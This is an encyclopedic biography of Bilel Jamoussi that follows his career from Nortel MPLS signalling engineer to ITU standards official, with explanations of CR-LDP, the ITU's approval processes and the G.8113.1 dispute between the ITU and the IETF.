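# Bilel Jamoussi: from Nortel network engineer to deputy director of the ITU's standards bureau

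## Education in Tunisia and the United States, and the institutions of his career

Bilel Jamoussi is a Tunisian computer engineer and international civil servant. Since 2023 he has been deputy director of the Telecommunication Standardization Bureau (TSB) in Geneva. The bureau is the permanent staff behind the technical standards of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications and digital technology. He came to the ITU in 2010 from the Canadian equipment maker Nortel, and he also heads the bureau's Study Groups and Policy Department, according to *Bilel Jamoussi*, an undated ITU staff biography.

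### Sfax and Penn State

Jamoussi comes from Sfax, a port on Tunisia's east coast. The fullest account of his schooling is a CV in *Candidature au poste de Directeur du Bureau de la normalisation des télécommunications*, which Hamadoun Touré (2014) sent to the member states as ITU secretary-general when Tunisia first nominated Jamoussi for director of the bureau. It lists a 1985 secondary diploma from Sfax, specialising in mathematics and technology, and three degrees in computer engineering from Pennsylvania State University: a bachelor's in 1989, a master's in 1992 and a doctorate in 1995. When Jamoussi stood again, Touré's successor Houlin Zhao (2022) circulated a second CV in *Candidatura para el puesto de Director de la Oficina de Normalización*, which gives the same degrees and years but omits the school diploma.

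Computer engineering combines electrical engineering and computer science, and its students learn to design both hardware and the programs that run on it. Jamoussi was also a teaching and research assistant at Penn State from 1989 to 1994. Graduate assistants in the United States usually teach undergraduates or work on a professor's project in return for a stipend. He left in 1994, a year before receiving his doctorate, to work in Ottawa for Bell-Northern Research, Nortel's research arm. He either finished his thesis while working there or had already finished it and was waiting for the degree.

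The subject of that thesis is harder to establish, as neither CV includes its title. The closest description is in the ITU's *Dr. Bilel Jamoussi*, his campaign leaflet for the 2022 election, where he lists his degrees under "communications networks". The profile *Bilel Jamoussi* on CSAuthors, a computer science co-authorship site, lists at least seven papers from between 1998 and 2007, but none from his student years. Databases of this kind have gaps for the early 1990s, especially in engineering conferences, so a paper from the thesis may well exist elsewhere.

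One press report names the wrong university. Before the 2022 election, the Tunisian news site Tunisie Numérique ran a story from the news agency TAP that called Jamoussi a graduate of the University of Pennsylvania, a private university in Philadelphia. Both CVs and the ITU's biographies name Penn State, a public university with its main campus in the middle of the state. This information presumably all comes from Jamoussi himself, but he is in a position to know. The error could have come from dropping "d'État" from "Université d'État de Pennsylvanie", the name used in the French CV.

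### What a technical standard does

A technical standard is a written specification that lets equipment from different makers work together. Suppose an office in Tunis calls one in Lyon, using phones made by rival companies that haven't seen each other's designs. The phone in Tunis turns a voice into a stream of bits, and the phone in Lyon turns the bits back into a voice. For this to work, both makers need to follow the same rules on details such as how often the phone measures the sound and how many bits it uses for each measurement.

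G.711, an ITU standard from 1972, settles this. The phone measures the sound 8,000 times a second and writes each measurement as 8 bits, which makes 64,000 bits a second in each direction. The standard also fixes the scale for turning a measurement into a number, with fine steps for quiet sounds and coarse steps for loud ones. If the second maker had assumed even steps, the phone in Lyon would receive every bit correctly, but the voice would still be distorted.

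G.711 contains two scales because the engineers did not agree on one. North America and Japan used one, and Europe and most other countries used the other. On calls between countries that use different scales, the side with the North American scale does the conversion. This is perhaps less elegant than a single scale, but the calls go through. Manufacturers still choose the chip, casing and price.

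The ITU calls its standards Recommendations, and companies may ignore them unless a law or a customer's contract requires them. Most companies follow the important ones anyway, since a phone that reaches only phones of the same brand is hard to sell. They also have good reason to send engineers to the meetings where the standards are written, because a company has a head start on its competitors if its product already meets the standard, and may be able to collect royalties if it holds a patent on the chosen method.

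### The IETF and the ITU

Jamoussi has worked in two organisations that write such specifications. While at Nortel he wrote for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the open body of engineers responsible for the internet's core protocols, the rules by which computers exchange data. In a biography for its 160th anniversary, the ITU calls him a "previous participant" in the IETF, which has no members. Anyone can join a mailing list, send in a draft and argue about it, and people formally take part as individuals, whoever employs them.

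The IETF also avoids formal votes on its specifications. A working group discusses a draft until its chair judges that there is "rough consensus", which is looser than unanimity but not the same as a majority. The chair has to ask whether the group has dealt with each technical objection on its merits, even if the objector remains dissatisfied. In principle, a single engineer who has found a real flaw can hold up a document, but fifty people cannot do so merely because they prefer another design. The IETF has no membership roll, so it would also have no good way to decide who gets a vote. The phrase "rough consensus" comes from David Clark, one of the internet's early architects, who summed up the engineers' creed in 1992 as "rough consensus and running code". "Running code" refers to the greater weight given to a design that several people have already built and tested than to one on paper.

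The IETF publishes its specifications as RFCs, a numbered series that also includes other memos. RFCs list their authors by name, and RFC 3212, which Jamoussi edited while at Nortel, lists fourteen (dblp's *Bilel Jamoussi*). The cover of an ITU Recommendation names the study group that prepared it instead of individual authors.

The ITU is a treaty organisation. Governments founded it in 1865 to coordinate telegraph traffic, and it became part of the UN system in 1949 (Fiona Alexander, *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling*, 2026). It has 194 member states. Companies, universities and other organisations can also join one of its branches. A company that joins is called a "sector member", and it pays a fee, sends delegates and submits proposals. The ITU counts over 1,000 companies and universities as members. Alexander gives the example of ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names and is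 now a sector member of the development branch.

The IETF and the ITU both seek consensus on technical texts, and ITU committees rarely vote on them. The two bodies differ in who takes part and who decides if agreement fails. ITU delegates speak for governments or companies, and governments decide on standards with consequences for policy or regulation. This gives a small country a formal standing that it could hardly get in the IETF, where influence goes to whoever can spare good engineers for years at a time. It also brings disputes between states into the committees' work.

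Alexander describes one such quarrel, over how far the UN should govern the internet. The United States and its allies wanted companies, civil society and governments to keep cooperating as they already did, while Russia and China favoured control by governments. She writes that the American side has largely prevailed and that the issue is receding. She is not neutral, since she managed the US government's handover of its oversight of ICANN. Still, the dispute explains why some engineers and governments care a great deal about which of the two bodies standardises something, apart from the quality of the result.

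### How the ITU is put together

The highest body is the Plenipotentiary Conference, a meeting of all the member states every four years. It sets the ITU's general policy and finances and fills the most senior posts. The latest took place in Doha in November 2026. Between conferences, a Council of 48 states meets every year in Geneva to oversee the organisation.

Below that, the work divides into three sectors, which deal with radio frequencies and satellite orbits, development in poorer countries, and standards. The standards sector, ITU-T, is the one relevant to Jamoussi's career. Its study groups do the engineering work. Each is a committee of delegates from governments and companies with its own technical field. Study Group 15, for example, covers optical transport networks, the fibre systems that carry traffic between cities and continents. Delegates bring written proposals, argue over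 them and gradually turn them into a draft Recommendation. For subjects too new for this process, ITU-T can set up a focus group, a temporary body open to outsiders that does preparatory work.

The World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly (WTSA) decides which study groups exist, what each covers and who chairs them. It normally meets every four years, but the pandemic delayed the 2020 assembly until March 2022. Jamoussi organised three assemblies, in Hammamet in 2016, Geneva in 2022 and New Delhi in 2024. The WTSA is separate from the Plenipotentiary Conference, which is also a large gathering of governments with a similar timetable. The WTSA runs the programme of one sector and has no say over who becomes its director.

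### Members, staff and elected officials

The TSB supports the sector's work, but members decide what goes into a standard. Jamoussi has worked both for a member company and on the TSB's staff, as the Touré document of 2014 shows. Between 2001 and 2009, when he was at Nortel, four employees under his supervision chaired ITU-T groups: Study Groups 4, 15 and 19, and the advisory group that oversees the sector's work between assemblies. They were delegates of a company with products to sell. From 2010, he instead helped member states reach the text of resolutions that the states then adopted. His CV says he "assisted" them at that year's Plenipotentiary Conference in Guadalajara with resolutions on subjects such as climate change and human exposure to electromagnetic fields. He did the same at the 2012 assembly in Dubai, where the resolutions included setting up a review committee for ITU-T.

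According to his 2022 campaign leaflet, this help included advising chairs and delegates, building consensus and stepping in with "diplomatic mediation when necessary". His department also published the ITU's *Operational Bulletin* in six languages and allocated international numbering resources for phones and connected devices to network operators. Allocating these resources is a real administrative power, although the staff exercise it under rules that the members wrote. A mediator who briefs the chairs and carries compromises between delegations can also affect an outcome without having a vote. It is difficult to judge from the leaflet how much Jamoussi did so, because it was meant to persuade governments of his skill as a mediator.

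The ITU's hierarchy also separates officials elected by states from everyone else. Most UN agencies have one elected head, but the ITU has five elected officials, according to its guide to the election process: the secretary-general, the deputy secretary-general and the directors of the three bureaus. Governments nominate the candidates, and member states elect them by secret ballot at the Plenipotentiary Conference, with one vote per state. Companies cannot vote, even for the director of the standardization bureau, although their engineers do much of the drafting in the committees it serves. Winning therefore takes diplomacy with governments as well as a reputation among engineers. Elected officials can serve at most two four-year terms in the same post but may then run for a different one.

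Jamoussi has twice been a candidate for one of these five posts and has never held one. Governments elect the deputy secretary-general, but Jamoussi's present job, deputy director of a bureau, is a staff position that the secretary-general fills in agreement with the bureau's director. The two-term limit does not apply to him, and he has worked under three successive directors: Malcolm Johnson of Britain, Chaesub Lee of South Korea and, since 2023, Seizo Onoe of Japan. Like elected officials, he may not take instructions from any government, including his own.

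Onoe won re-election in Doha on 13 November 2026 as the only candidate. His second term runs from January 2027 to December 2030, according to 日本時事新聞's *ITU電気通信標準化局長に尾上誠蔵氏が再選 2030年末まで2期目* (2026), a Japanese news report. He cannot stand for a third under the present rules.

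## Nortel, 1994 to 2009: signalling for MPLS networks and corporate standards work

Jamoussi spent his first five years at Nortel in Ottawa and the next ten in Billerica, Massachusetts. In the CV that Touré circulated in 2014, he describes himself as a senior engineer and development team leader until 1999, and then as director of standards and technology. In a more detailed CV from November 2009, published in Leaders' *Who's Who* (2009), a directory on a Tunisian news site, he writes that in Billerica he first ran a group for advanced technology and customer network design, then took over Nortel's standards strategy in 2001. Tawfik Jelassi, the minister who signed Tunisia's nomination letter in 2014, wrote that Jamoussi had been director for all fifteen years, but by Jamoussi's own dates he was director for only ten.

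In Ottawa he led a team that wrote routing software, and he developed features for Nortel's Passport line of data switches. He then began working on Multiprotocol Label Switching (MPLS), the subject of most of his published work.

### Forwarding packets by label

An ordinary internet router looks up each packet's destination address in a table and sends the packet to the neighbouring router on the shortest route, which does the same. Nobody has to plan the routes, but all the traffic for one destination tends to take the same route. If two routes lead from Ottawa to Boston, the shorter one can become congested while the other is nearly empty.

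With MPLS, the operator can choose the route. The first router in the operator's network reads the address, selects a path and puts a short label in front of the packet. The routers after it look only at the label. Each has a table with entries such as "label 8 from router A: change to 42 and send to router D". The last router removes the label, and routers beyond it forward the packet by its address again.

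Nortel already had its own label-switching system. Jamoussi, Jamieson and colleagues (1998), in *Nortel's Virtual Network Switching (VNS) Overview*, described it as proven in working networks over several years. A VNS label identifies the exit router and stays the same across the network, while each router along the way works out the next hop itself. Traffic can spread over equally good paths, but the entry router cannot set the route. In an August 1998 draft, Jamoussi (1998) proposed a way to connect VNS networks to MPLS ones without returning to address lookups at the border. This would presumably have let Nortel's customers adopt MPLS gradually.

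### Setting up a path with CR-LDP

Routers need a signalling protocol to fill in their label tables. The basic one for MPLS is the Label Distribution Protocol (LDP), which follows the routing tables and so produces the same shortest routes as before. *Constraint-Based LSP Setup using LDP* (Jamoussi, Andersson and colleagues, 2002), published as RFC 3212, describes CR-LDP, an extension of LDP for paths that have to meet conditions, such as a certain bandwidth or a route over particular routers. The IETF's MPLS working group agreed in December 1997 that LDP should support chosen routes, and adopted the CR-LDP draft a year later. As editor, Jamoussi was responsible for the text, which had fourteen authors.

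The entry router sends a "label request" along the chosen route, listing the routers to pass through and the bandwidth the path needs. If a router has enough free capacity, it reserves what the path needs, removes itself from the list and forwards the request. The exit router replies with a "label mapping", which travels back along the same route, and each router on the way gives its upstream neighbour a label to use. The path is ready when the mapping reaches the entry router.

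Suppose an operator has five routers, labelled A to E, and a customer who needs 300 megabits per second (Mbit/s) from A to E. The short route goes through B, and the long one goes through C and D.

| Link | Free before (Mbit/s) | Free after (Mbit/s) |
|---|---|---|
| A–B | 500 | 500 |
| B–E | 100 | 100 |
| A–C | 700 | 400 |
| C–D | 600 | 300 |
| D–E | 400 | 100 |

A's slightly outdated information about the network still shows room between B and E, so A tries the short route first. B has only 100 Mbit/s free towards E, so it sends back a "Resource Unavailable" notice, and A releases the bandwidth it had reserved on its link to B. Since that link had enough room, the shortage must be further on, and A calculates a new route that avoids B.

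The second request lists C, D and E. C reserves 300 Mbit/s towards D, and D reserves the same amount towards E. E is the last router on the list, so it picks a label, say 17, and sends it to D. D then sends label 42 to C, and C sends label 8 to A. A now puts label 8 on the customer's packets, C changes it to 42, D changes it to 17, and E removes it. Traffic in the other direction needs a second path, because CR-LDP paths run only one way.

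Instead of refusing, B could have reduced the request to 100 Mbit/s and passed it on if A had marked the bandwidth as negotiable. B could also have displaced an existing path. Each path has a "setup priority", which applies when it is new, and a "holding priority", which applies once it is established. Both range from 0 (most important) to 7. Subject to the operator's policy, a new path with setup priority 2 could displace an existing one with holding priority 5.

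A rate such as 300 Mbit/s also needs an exact definition, since packets arrive in bursts. The specification defines it with a "token bucket", a running count of the bytes that the customer may send. The count starts at a maximum, the committed burst size, and refills at the committed rate, here 37.5 million bytes per second. A packet of B bytes is within the rate if the count is at least B when the packet arrives, and the count then falls by B. With a burst size of 150,000 bytes, the customer could send 100 packets of 1,500 bytes at once, but the 101st would exceed the committed rate. The operator and the customer agree separately on whether to drop such a packet or only mark it.

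Customers may later need more bandwidth. *LSP Modification Using CR-LDP* (Ash, Lee and colleagues, 2002), which Jamoussi co-wrote, describes how to change a path without interrupting it. If the customer in the example now needs 400 Mbit/s, the link from D to E has only 100 Mbit/s left, which is too little for a second path of that size. A therefore sends a new request with the existing path's identifier, and each router reserves only the extra 100 Mbit/s. A then moves the traffic to the new labels and releases the old ones.

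### The contest with RSVP-TE

A rival protocol, RSVP-TE, did the same job. It extended RSVP, an older protocol for reserving capacity on internet routes, much as CR-LDP extended LDP. RSVP-TE and CR-LDP differ mainly in how neighbouring routers keep their records of paths up to date. CR-LDP messages travel over TCP, the internet's usual method for reliable delivery. TCP resends anything that gets lost, so a router only has to send a request once.

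RSVP had no such guarantee, so routers repeated their messages, by default about every 30 seconds, and deleted a reservation if the repeats stopped. With 30,000 paths, maintaining existing reservations took at least a thousand messages a second. One benefit was that reservations left over after a crash disappeared by themselves. In 2001 the IETF published an extension that reduced the overhead, which weakened the case for CR-LDP.

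Ash, Girish and colleagues (2002), again including Jamoussi, made that case in *Applicability Statement for CR-LDP*. They estimated that a router might need 200 bytes or less to track a path, and thought one router could support a hundred thousand or even a million paths in fairly stable conditions. These were the designers' expectations rather than measurements. They also acknowledged that there was "no consensus on which protocol is technically superior" and advised operators to choose according to their needs.

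In a mailing-list exchange in 2001, Jamoussi accepted that the market had settled on RSVP-TE for traffic engineering (steering traffic away from congested links), but he called traffic engineering "ONE of the many MPLS applications". Kireeti Kompella, an engineer at Juniper Networks, replied that the application was irrelevant because both protocols did the same thing in slightly different ways. Jamoussi answered that only time would tell.

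Kompella also teased Jamoussi about consistency. In an ideal world, he wrote, CR-LDP would have been the right choice, since it extended a protocol that MPLS already had. Yet in a separate dispute about optical equipment, Jamoussi was now arguing for a new protocol rather than an extension of an existing one. Jamoussi replied that the situations were very different and that RSVP-TE was itself an extension of RSVP. The point about RSVP-TE is true, but it also undercuts one of the arguments for CR-LDP.

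He was right that MPLS had other uses. In an undated article, IT World Canada reported that most of Cisco's 80-plus MPLS customers used it for virtual private networks (VPNs), which connect a company's offices over a carrier's shared network. Most of these VPNs needed only plain LDP, not CR-LDP.

The IETF settled the matter after a June 2002 survey of 22 implementations of GMPLS, a version of MPLS extended to optical and other equipment. Of these, 21 included RSVP-TE signalling and only three included CR-LDP. *The Multiprotocol Label Switching (MPLS) Working Group decision on MPLS signaling protocols* (Andersson and Swallow, 2003) records the discussion that followed. At a meeting in Yokohama that July, engineers asked whether it was reasonable to keep two protocols for the same purpose. The two might diverge, and they were causing duplicate work in several groups.

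The first proposal was to take CR-LDP off the standards track and reclassify it as "Informational". Some participants objected that other organisations' standards referred to RFC 3212, and that the IETF had no documented procedure for such a demotion. As a compromise, the group agreed to develop only RSVP-TE and start no new work on CR-LDP, but to finish the drafts already under way and leave the status of RFC 3212 unchanged. Close to 90% of the people in the discussion supported or at least accepted this.

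Loa Andersson co-wrote the CR-LDP specification and George Swallow co-wrote the RSVP-TE one, so both sides helped write the record. Neither reports a finding that CR-LDP was technically worse. The group's reasons were adoption and the effort of maintaining two protocols, and the decision is hard to fault on those grounds.

CR-LDP also had a user in Geneva, the ITU's Study Group 15, which had selected it as one of several protocols for optical networks that set up connections automatically. A month after the IETF's decision, the Nortel engineer Osama Aboul-Magd reported the selection in *Documentation of IANA assignments for Constraint-Based LSP setup using LDP (CR-LDP) Extensions* (2003). The ITU's version added "crankback", in which a refusal also identifies where capacity ran out. Router A could work this out in a network of five routers, but not in one with hundreds.

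### Four RFCs and 23 patents

In his 2014 CV, Jamoussi lists himself as editor and co-author of four RFCs, which he describes as "normes de l'Internet", or internet standards. The IETF's document database confirms the number, listing the three on CR-LDP (RFCs 3212, 3213 and 3214) and the VNS overview, RFC 2340. The description is too generous, because the VNS overview and the applicability statement are Informational documents, and each begins with a notice that it does not specify an internet standard. The RFC Editor, which publishes the series, lists the main specification as a "Proposed Standard", at the time the lowest of three levels. The 2003 decision left it there, along with the document on changing paths. Even so, 30 other RFCs cite the main specification.

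His patent count has a similar history. His 2009 CV lists 22 US patents "granted and filed", and ITU's 2013 staff biography, *JAMOUSSI Bilel*, repeats that wording. By January 2014 the ITU had changed this to 22 granted. According to the dates in Patent Leaderboard's compiled list, *Issued Patents All Time*, he had 14 granted patents when he wrote the 2009 CV and 21 in January 2014. The 22nd was granted that May and the 23rd in December, so Jelassi's figure of 22 in August 2014 was correct. Several patents continue earlier ones under the same name, and the 23 have only 15 different titles.

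Maged Beshai is a co-inventor on 16 of the patents, most of which deal with optical burst switching, a technique that carriers have made little use of. A router at the edge of an optical network collects packets into a large burst, and the network opens an optical path just long enough for the burst to pass through. The switches along the way then don't have to convert every packet from light to electrical signals and back.

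A patent on VPNs is closer to his IETF work. With older methods, an operator had to configure a link between each pair of a customer's offices by hand, or 45 links for ten offices. In *Multi-protocol label switching virtual private networks* (Jamieson, Jamoussi and colleagues, 2006), the operator instead gives the same identifier to every edge router that serves the customer. The routers announce their identifiers across the network, and those with matching identifiers set up labelled paths between themselves. The four inventors applied for the patent in August 1998, the same month they sent the IETF a draft on the subject, *MPLS VPN Architecture* (Jamieson, Jamoussi and colleagues, 1998). If the IETF had adopted a design that the patent covered, Nortel might have been able to charge its competitors for using it. The draft expired without becoming an RFC.

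His first patent, from 2000, is about bandwidth on a group of physical links that work together as one. A Canadian patent text with the same title, *Dynamic Connection Bandwidth Control*, gives the example of a Passport switch with four links of about 2 Mbit/s each. When the group loses capacity, the switch slows the connections that can tolerate it and drops some of the others.

### Running Nortel's standards work

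From 2001, Jamoussi's job was to decide where Nortel should take part in standards work and what it should try to achieve there. In 2014 he said he had led the company's participation in more than 90 standards bodies and consortia, with 50 staff and an annual budget of $10 million. His 2009 CV gives the staff and budget figures as peaks, describing a group that "reached over 50" engineers and a budget of "up to $10M". The team worked in Canada, France, Britain and the United States.

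He measured its success largely by the posts it held. In the 2009 CV he counts 110 leadership positions in 45 organisations. He also says his new procedures cut the cost of Nortel's standards work by over 30% while its contributions rose by 20%. No outside source confirms these figures. He also writes that he played the key role in starting three ITU focus groups, on next-generation networks, open communications architecture and internet television, though in the 2014 CV he gives the number as five.

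Jamoussi also held posts in the Standards Association of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which publishes the standards for Ethernet and Wi-Fi. He was on its board of governors in 2007 and 2008 and won three terms on its corporate advisory group, from 2005 to 2010. According to Leaders, he led the work on the association's international strategy, which included applying to join two of the ITU's sectors, and became its liaison to both. He organised a meeting of the advisory group in Tunis in May 2007, and he moderated a technology forum in Tunisia in 2007 and 2008 at the invitation of the communications minister.

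From 2006 to 2008, Jamoussi was Nortel's project leader and spokesman for One Laptop per Child, a project that grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to build cheap laptops for schools in poor countries. Nortel was one of its corporate backers. The laptops could form a wireless mesh, in which each machine passes on its neighbours' data. A pupil too far from the school's antenna could still get online if there were enough other laptops in between.

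In the 2014 CV, Jamoussi writes that he led the development of this mesh and that it later became the standard IEEE 802.11s. In fact, the mesh largely came from the standard. The IEEE started work on 802.11s in 2004, before the laptop project existed, and the laptops used an early draft of it on a Marvell radio chip. Nortel did belong to one of the two company alliances whose merged proposal became the first draft in 2006, so Jamoussi's team may well have contributed to the standard. In its 2013 biography of him, the ITU says only that he "contributed to" the laptop initiative.

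Nortel filed for protection from its creditors in January 2009 and spent the rest of the year selling its businesses. Ericsson bought much of the mobile network division, Avaya bought the division for business customers, and Ciena agreed to buy the optical division. Jamoussi's CV appeared in Leaders on 24 November, two days after Nortel chose Ciena's bid, and he started at the ITU in January 2010. He has not given a reason for the move in any of his published CVs or biographies.

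## Running the ITU's Study Groups Department, 2010 to 2023

Jamoussi ran the Study Groups Department for 13 years, from January 2010 until he became deputy director. In its 2013 staff biography, the ITU described him as responsible for organising and managing the study groups, focus groups and several coordination groups, along with their secretariat. The members chose each study group's chair from among their own delegates. The chair led the technical discussion, while the department handled documents, meetings and procedure.

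### How a Recommendation is made

The 2016 edition of G.8113.1, for example, deals with MPLS, the technology Jamoussi had worked on at Nortel. Carriers that use MPLS in their backbone networks need to know at once when a path fails. G.8113.1 defines short test messages for this, in a format that both ends of the path must share. The equipment at one end can send 300 of them a second. If none reach the other end for about 12 milliseconds, the receiving end raises an alarm and traffic can move to a spare path.

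The ITU's *Resolution 1* (2022) contains the sector's rules of procedure. A study group works on "Questions", or descriptions of areas to study, and normally takes on a new one only after at least four states or companies promise to support the work. A member then submits a written proposal, or "contribution", for instance for a new kind of test message. Delegates debate it in a meeting led by a rapporteur, and an editor adds whatever they agree on to the draft. Rapporteurs and editors usually come from the members too. The department's staff publish the contribution, set up the meeting and advise the chair on the rules, but have no say in whether the new message is a good idea.

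Delegates give their "consent" when they think the draft is ready. They did so for this edition on 26 February 2016, according to the ITU's *AAP Recommendation* (2016). The staff need a complete edited text and a summary by the time the bureau's director announces a "last call". Member states and companies then have four weeks to comment, and anyone who objects should give reasons and suggest changes. In July 2010, the IEEE responded to a draft about Ethernet equipment on a short form, the *ITU-T AAP comment submission form for the period 2009-2012* (2010), where it could tick a box to support or reject the draft.

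If nobody raises anything more serious than a spelling mistake during the four-week last call, the draft becomes a Recommendation without another meeting. G.8113.1 was probably approved this way in 2016, because approval came on 13 April, 47 days after consent. A substantial comment would have added at least three weeks, bringing the total to at least 49 days.

Those time limits come from Recommendation A.8, reproduced in the ITU's *Report of the second meeting of the Telecommunication Standardization Advisory Group* (2023). If a draft draws substantial comments, experts from the group revise it. The chair then decides, "in consultation with TSB", whether to put it out for a three-week review or hold it for the next meeting. This is one of the few points where the staff have a formal say in what happens to a text. If the draft goes to a meeting, delegates first try to reach agreement without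 opposition. If they can't, the governments present consult their companies, and the draft passes unless two or more governments oppose it.

The ITU has used this fast route since 2001. Light Reading's *ITU Speeds Standards Process* reported that the comment period for the first two texts ended on 28 February that year and that the study group's managers declared them approved the next day.

A slower, traditional route is for subjects on which governments want more control. The resulting Recommendations have the same status.

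| | Fast route | Traditional route |
|---|---|---|
| Typical subjects | Technical specifications | Phone numbering, tariffs and other policy or regulatory matters |
| Members' first decision | Consent | "Determination" that the text is ready |
| Who can respond | States and companies | States only |
| Time to respond | Four weeks | About eleven weeks or more |
| Condition for going ahead | No substantial comments | Support in at least 70% of replies |
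| States needed to block it at a meeting | Two | One |

On the traditional route, the staff send the text to every government and count the replies. Governments that don't answer don't affect the result, so if only 20 of the 194 member states reply, 14 in favour are enough for the study group to consider approval. At the meeting, a government that dislikes the text but doesn't want to block it can have its reservations recorded in a note to the Recommendation.

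The members also choose the route, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a vote. They can't change it after determination. A study group that can't agree on a text can pass it to the WTSA.

### The dispute over G.8113.1

The first edition of G.8113.1 needed all of these steps because the IETF thought the ITU shouldn't be writing it. In 2008 the two bodies had agreed that the IETF would adapt MPLS for carriers' transport networks. By 2011 the IETF was extending MPLS's existing test tools, but some carriers and manufacturers in the ITU's Study Group 15 preferred a competing set based on Ethernet.

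In February 2011 the study group held a rare vote and went ahead with the Ethernet set. The ITU (2011) defended the vote in a press release, complaining that the IETF had missed a deadline in 2009 and then disbanded its design team. Malcolm Johnson, the standards bureau's director, added that carriers had already installed over 100,000 devices and needed a standard for them. In *Statement relating to today's ITU-T SG15 MPLS development decision* (Chambers, 2011), the IETF and the Internet Society called the vote a "serious breach" of the 2008 agreement and warned that products built to the two designs would not work together.

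Both sides had a reasonable case. Carriers had waited for years, but a second set of tools would make it harder to connect equipment from different manufacturers. The IETF had stopped work on Jamoussi's CR-LDP in 2003 for much the same reason.

At the February meeting, the delegates also moved G.8113.1 from the fast approval route to the traditional one, which allowed a single opposing government to block the text.

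The ITU also needed the IETF to assign a code point, the number in front of a test message that lets MPLS equipment recognise it. In the ITU's *Proposed scenario and actions to resolve the MPLS-TP issues in SG15* (2011), the study group's chair, Yoichi Maeda, suggested approving both sets of tools in December on condition that the IETF assigned the number within four weeks. Johnson pursued the idea with the IETF's chair, Russ Housley, in *Email exchange between the Director of TSB and the IETF Chair* (Johnson and Housley, 2011), offering a new title and changes in terminology. Housley welcomed the title but also wanted technical changes, and he pointed out that the number depended on a consensus in the IETF, which nobody could promise.

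The study group did not approve the text that December. In a letter the IETF (2012) posted on its mailing list, the group gave the missing number as one reason. Nurit (2011), an engineer who attended the closing session, mainly heard people cite the lack of consensus.

The study group referred the text to the WTSA in Dubai, which approved it on 20 November 2012, the assembly's opening day. A day later the RFC Editor announced the code point, in *Allocation of a Generic Associated Channel Type for ITU-T MPLS Transport Profile* (Betts, 2012). The IETF's steering group added a note that it did not endorse the ITU's tools and recommended the IETF's. The carriers had their standard, but the industry now had two sets of tools, which the IETF had wanted to avoid. Relations later recovered. In February 2016 the IETF (2016) wrote to thank the study group for news that its MPLS transport Recommendations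 had received final approval, and called this a step in their joint project.

It is unclear what part Jamoussi played. Andersson, Callon and Swallow copied him on an IETF letter that August, *Reply to ITU Liaison Statement regarding MPLS-TP Linear Protection* (2012), but he was one of 20 addressees and the letter was about a different Recommendation. He knew the technology better than most ITU officials, and he had edited an MPLS specification with Loa Andersson, one of the letter's three signatories. That may have helped in private, but the director negotiated publicly for the bureau, and even he couldn't guarantee how the study group would vote or get the IETF to assign a number.

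### Two assemblies

The department is busiest around the WTSA. Under Resolution 1, staff must publish the study groups' reports at least 35 days before the assembly opens, and members can submit proposals until 21 days before. Translators then have three weeks to put the late proposals into the ITU's other official languages.

Jamoussi's 2022 CV, which Zhao circulated, lists him as organiser of WTSA-16 in Hammamet, Tunisia, and as master of ceremonies at the symposium held with it. The CV dates both to November 2016, although the assembly opened on 25 October. Delegates spend much of an assembly working slowly through texts. Live captions the ITU published from one session show them going through the rules of procedure clause by clause, and at one point the chair had to check the outcome of a separate consultation between the United States and Russia.

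Before the pandemic, the ITU had planned to hold the next assembly, WTSA-20, in Hyderabad in November 2020. In a 2022 interview with the ITU's magazine, Jamoussi says he put together the standards sector's response plan, which included postponing the assembly "until February 2022". The assembly actually met in Geneva from 1 to 9 March 2022. He may have been thinking of its opening symposium on 28 February.

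He was secretary of the plenary, the full meeting that takes the assembly's final decisions. A plenary secretary makes sure that the chair has the right documents in the right order and knows what the rules allow. Jamoussi says he handled "a range of challenging agenda items" but doesn't say which. Nizar Ben Neji, Tunisia's communications minister, wrote that everyone at the assembly had been able to see Jamoussi's talent for negotiation and consensus, but he was writing to nominate Jamoussi for director. One of the larger questions was the structure of the study groups. The delegates kept all eleven and asked for further study of a reform.

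### Work for developing countries

A large equipment maker can send a dozen engineers to a two-week meeting in Geneva, but a regulator in a poor country may have nobody to spare and no travel budget, and then has to live with standards that others wrote. The ITU calls this difference the "standardization gap", and since the early 2000s its members have passed resolutions telling the staff to narrow it. Jamoussi lists leading the resulting programme, Bridging the Standardization Gap, among his achievements.

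The programme offers fellowships that help pay for delegates to attend, and training in how to write a contribution and defend it in a meeting. It also helps countries set up national committees that agree on a position beforehand. Study groups can also form regional groups, so that neighbouring countries can prepare joint proposals closer to home. The regional groups of Study Group 3, which covers tariffs, can start the approval of a Recommendation that applies only to their own region, and the bureau then consults only the states in that region.

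Resolution 1 requires the director to publish the number of fellowships requested and granted for each study group meeting. These figures are useful for checking spending, but a delegate can attend on a fellowship without submitting anything. The number of contributions from developing countries, and how much of their content is kept in the final texts, would be a better measure of the programme. Jamoussi gives no figures of either kind in the 2022 CV or interview.

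His other main project for developing countries was on digital payments. In countries where many people have no bank account, people often keep money in an account linked to their phone number and pay by text message or phone menu. This makes the phone company part of the payment system. The telecoms regulator supervises the phone company while the central bank supervises payments, so both can easily miss a weakness that falls between their responsibilities.

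In "SIM swap" fraud, for example, a thief persuades the phone company to move a victim's number to a new SIM card, receives the victim's security codes and empties the account. The phone company knows that the SIM has changed, and the payment provider knows that someone is trying to withdraw money, but either fact alone looks harmless.

The ITU set up a focus group on digital financial services in 2014. In 2017 it started the Financial Inclusion Global Initiative (FIGI) with the World Bank and the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures, a committee of central banks. The ITU led FIGI's work on security. It advised payment providers to check for SIM swaps, in which a number has recently moved to a new card, and drew up a model agreement for cooperation between telecoms regulators and central banks. The advice and the model agreement become binding only when a national regulator adopts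 them.

The money came from the Gates Foundation. Jamoussi says in his 2022 CV that he secured and managed a multi-million-dollar grant from it between 2014 and 2020, which fits the dates of the two projects, though he doesn't give the exact amount. The ITU writes in an undated biography on FIGI's website that he "has also been credited" with bringing the telecoms and financial sectors together, but doesn't say by whom. Managing the grant is a more specific achievement, and probably the clearest case from these years of a project that depended on him as well as on the members.

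### Companies and cities

In the 2022 interview, Jamoussi says "we succeeded in attracting 200 new private sector companies" to the standards sector in four years. His CV from the same year gives the ITU's private-sector membership as 800, so the new companies would have made up to a quarter of it if they had all stayed. He doesn't say how many companies left in that time. The ITU also introduced a cheaper form of membership for small companies in 2020, which probably attracted some of the 200. In its biographies of him, the ITU credits his "innovative approach" with starting work on subjects such as blockchain and quantum technology that attracted new kinds of members.

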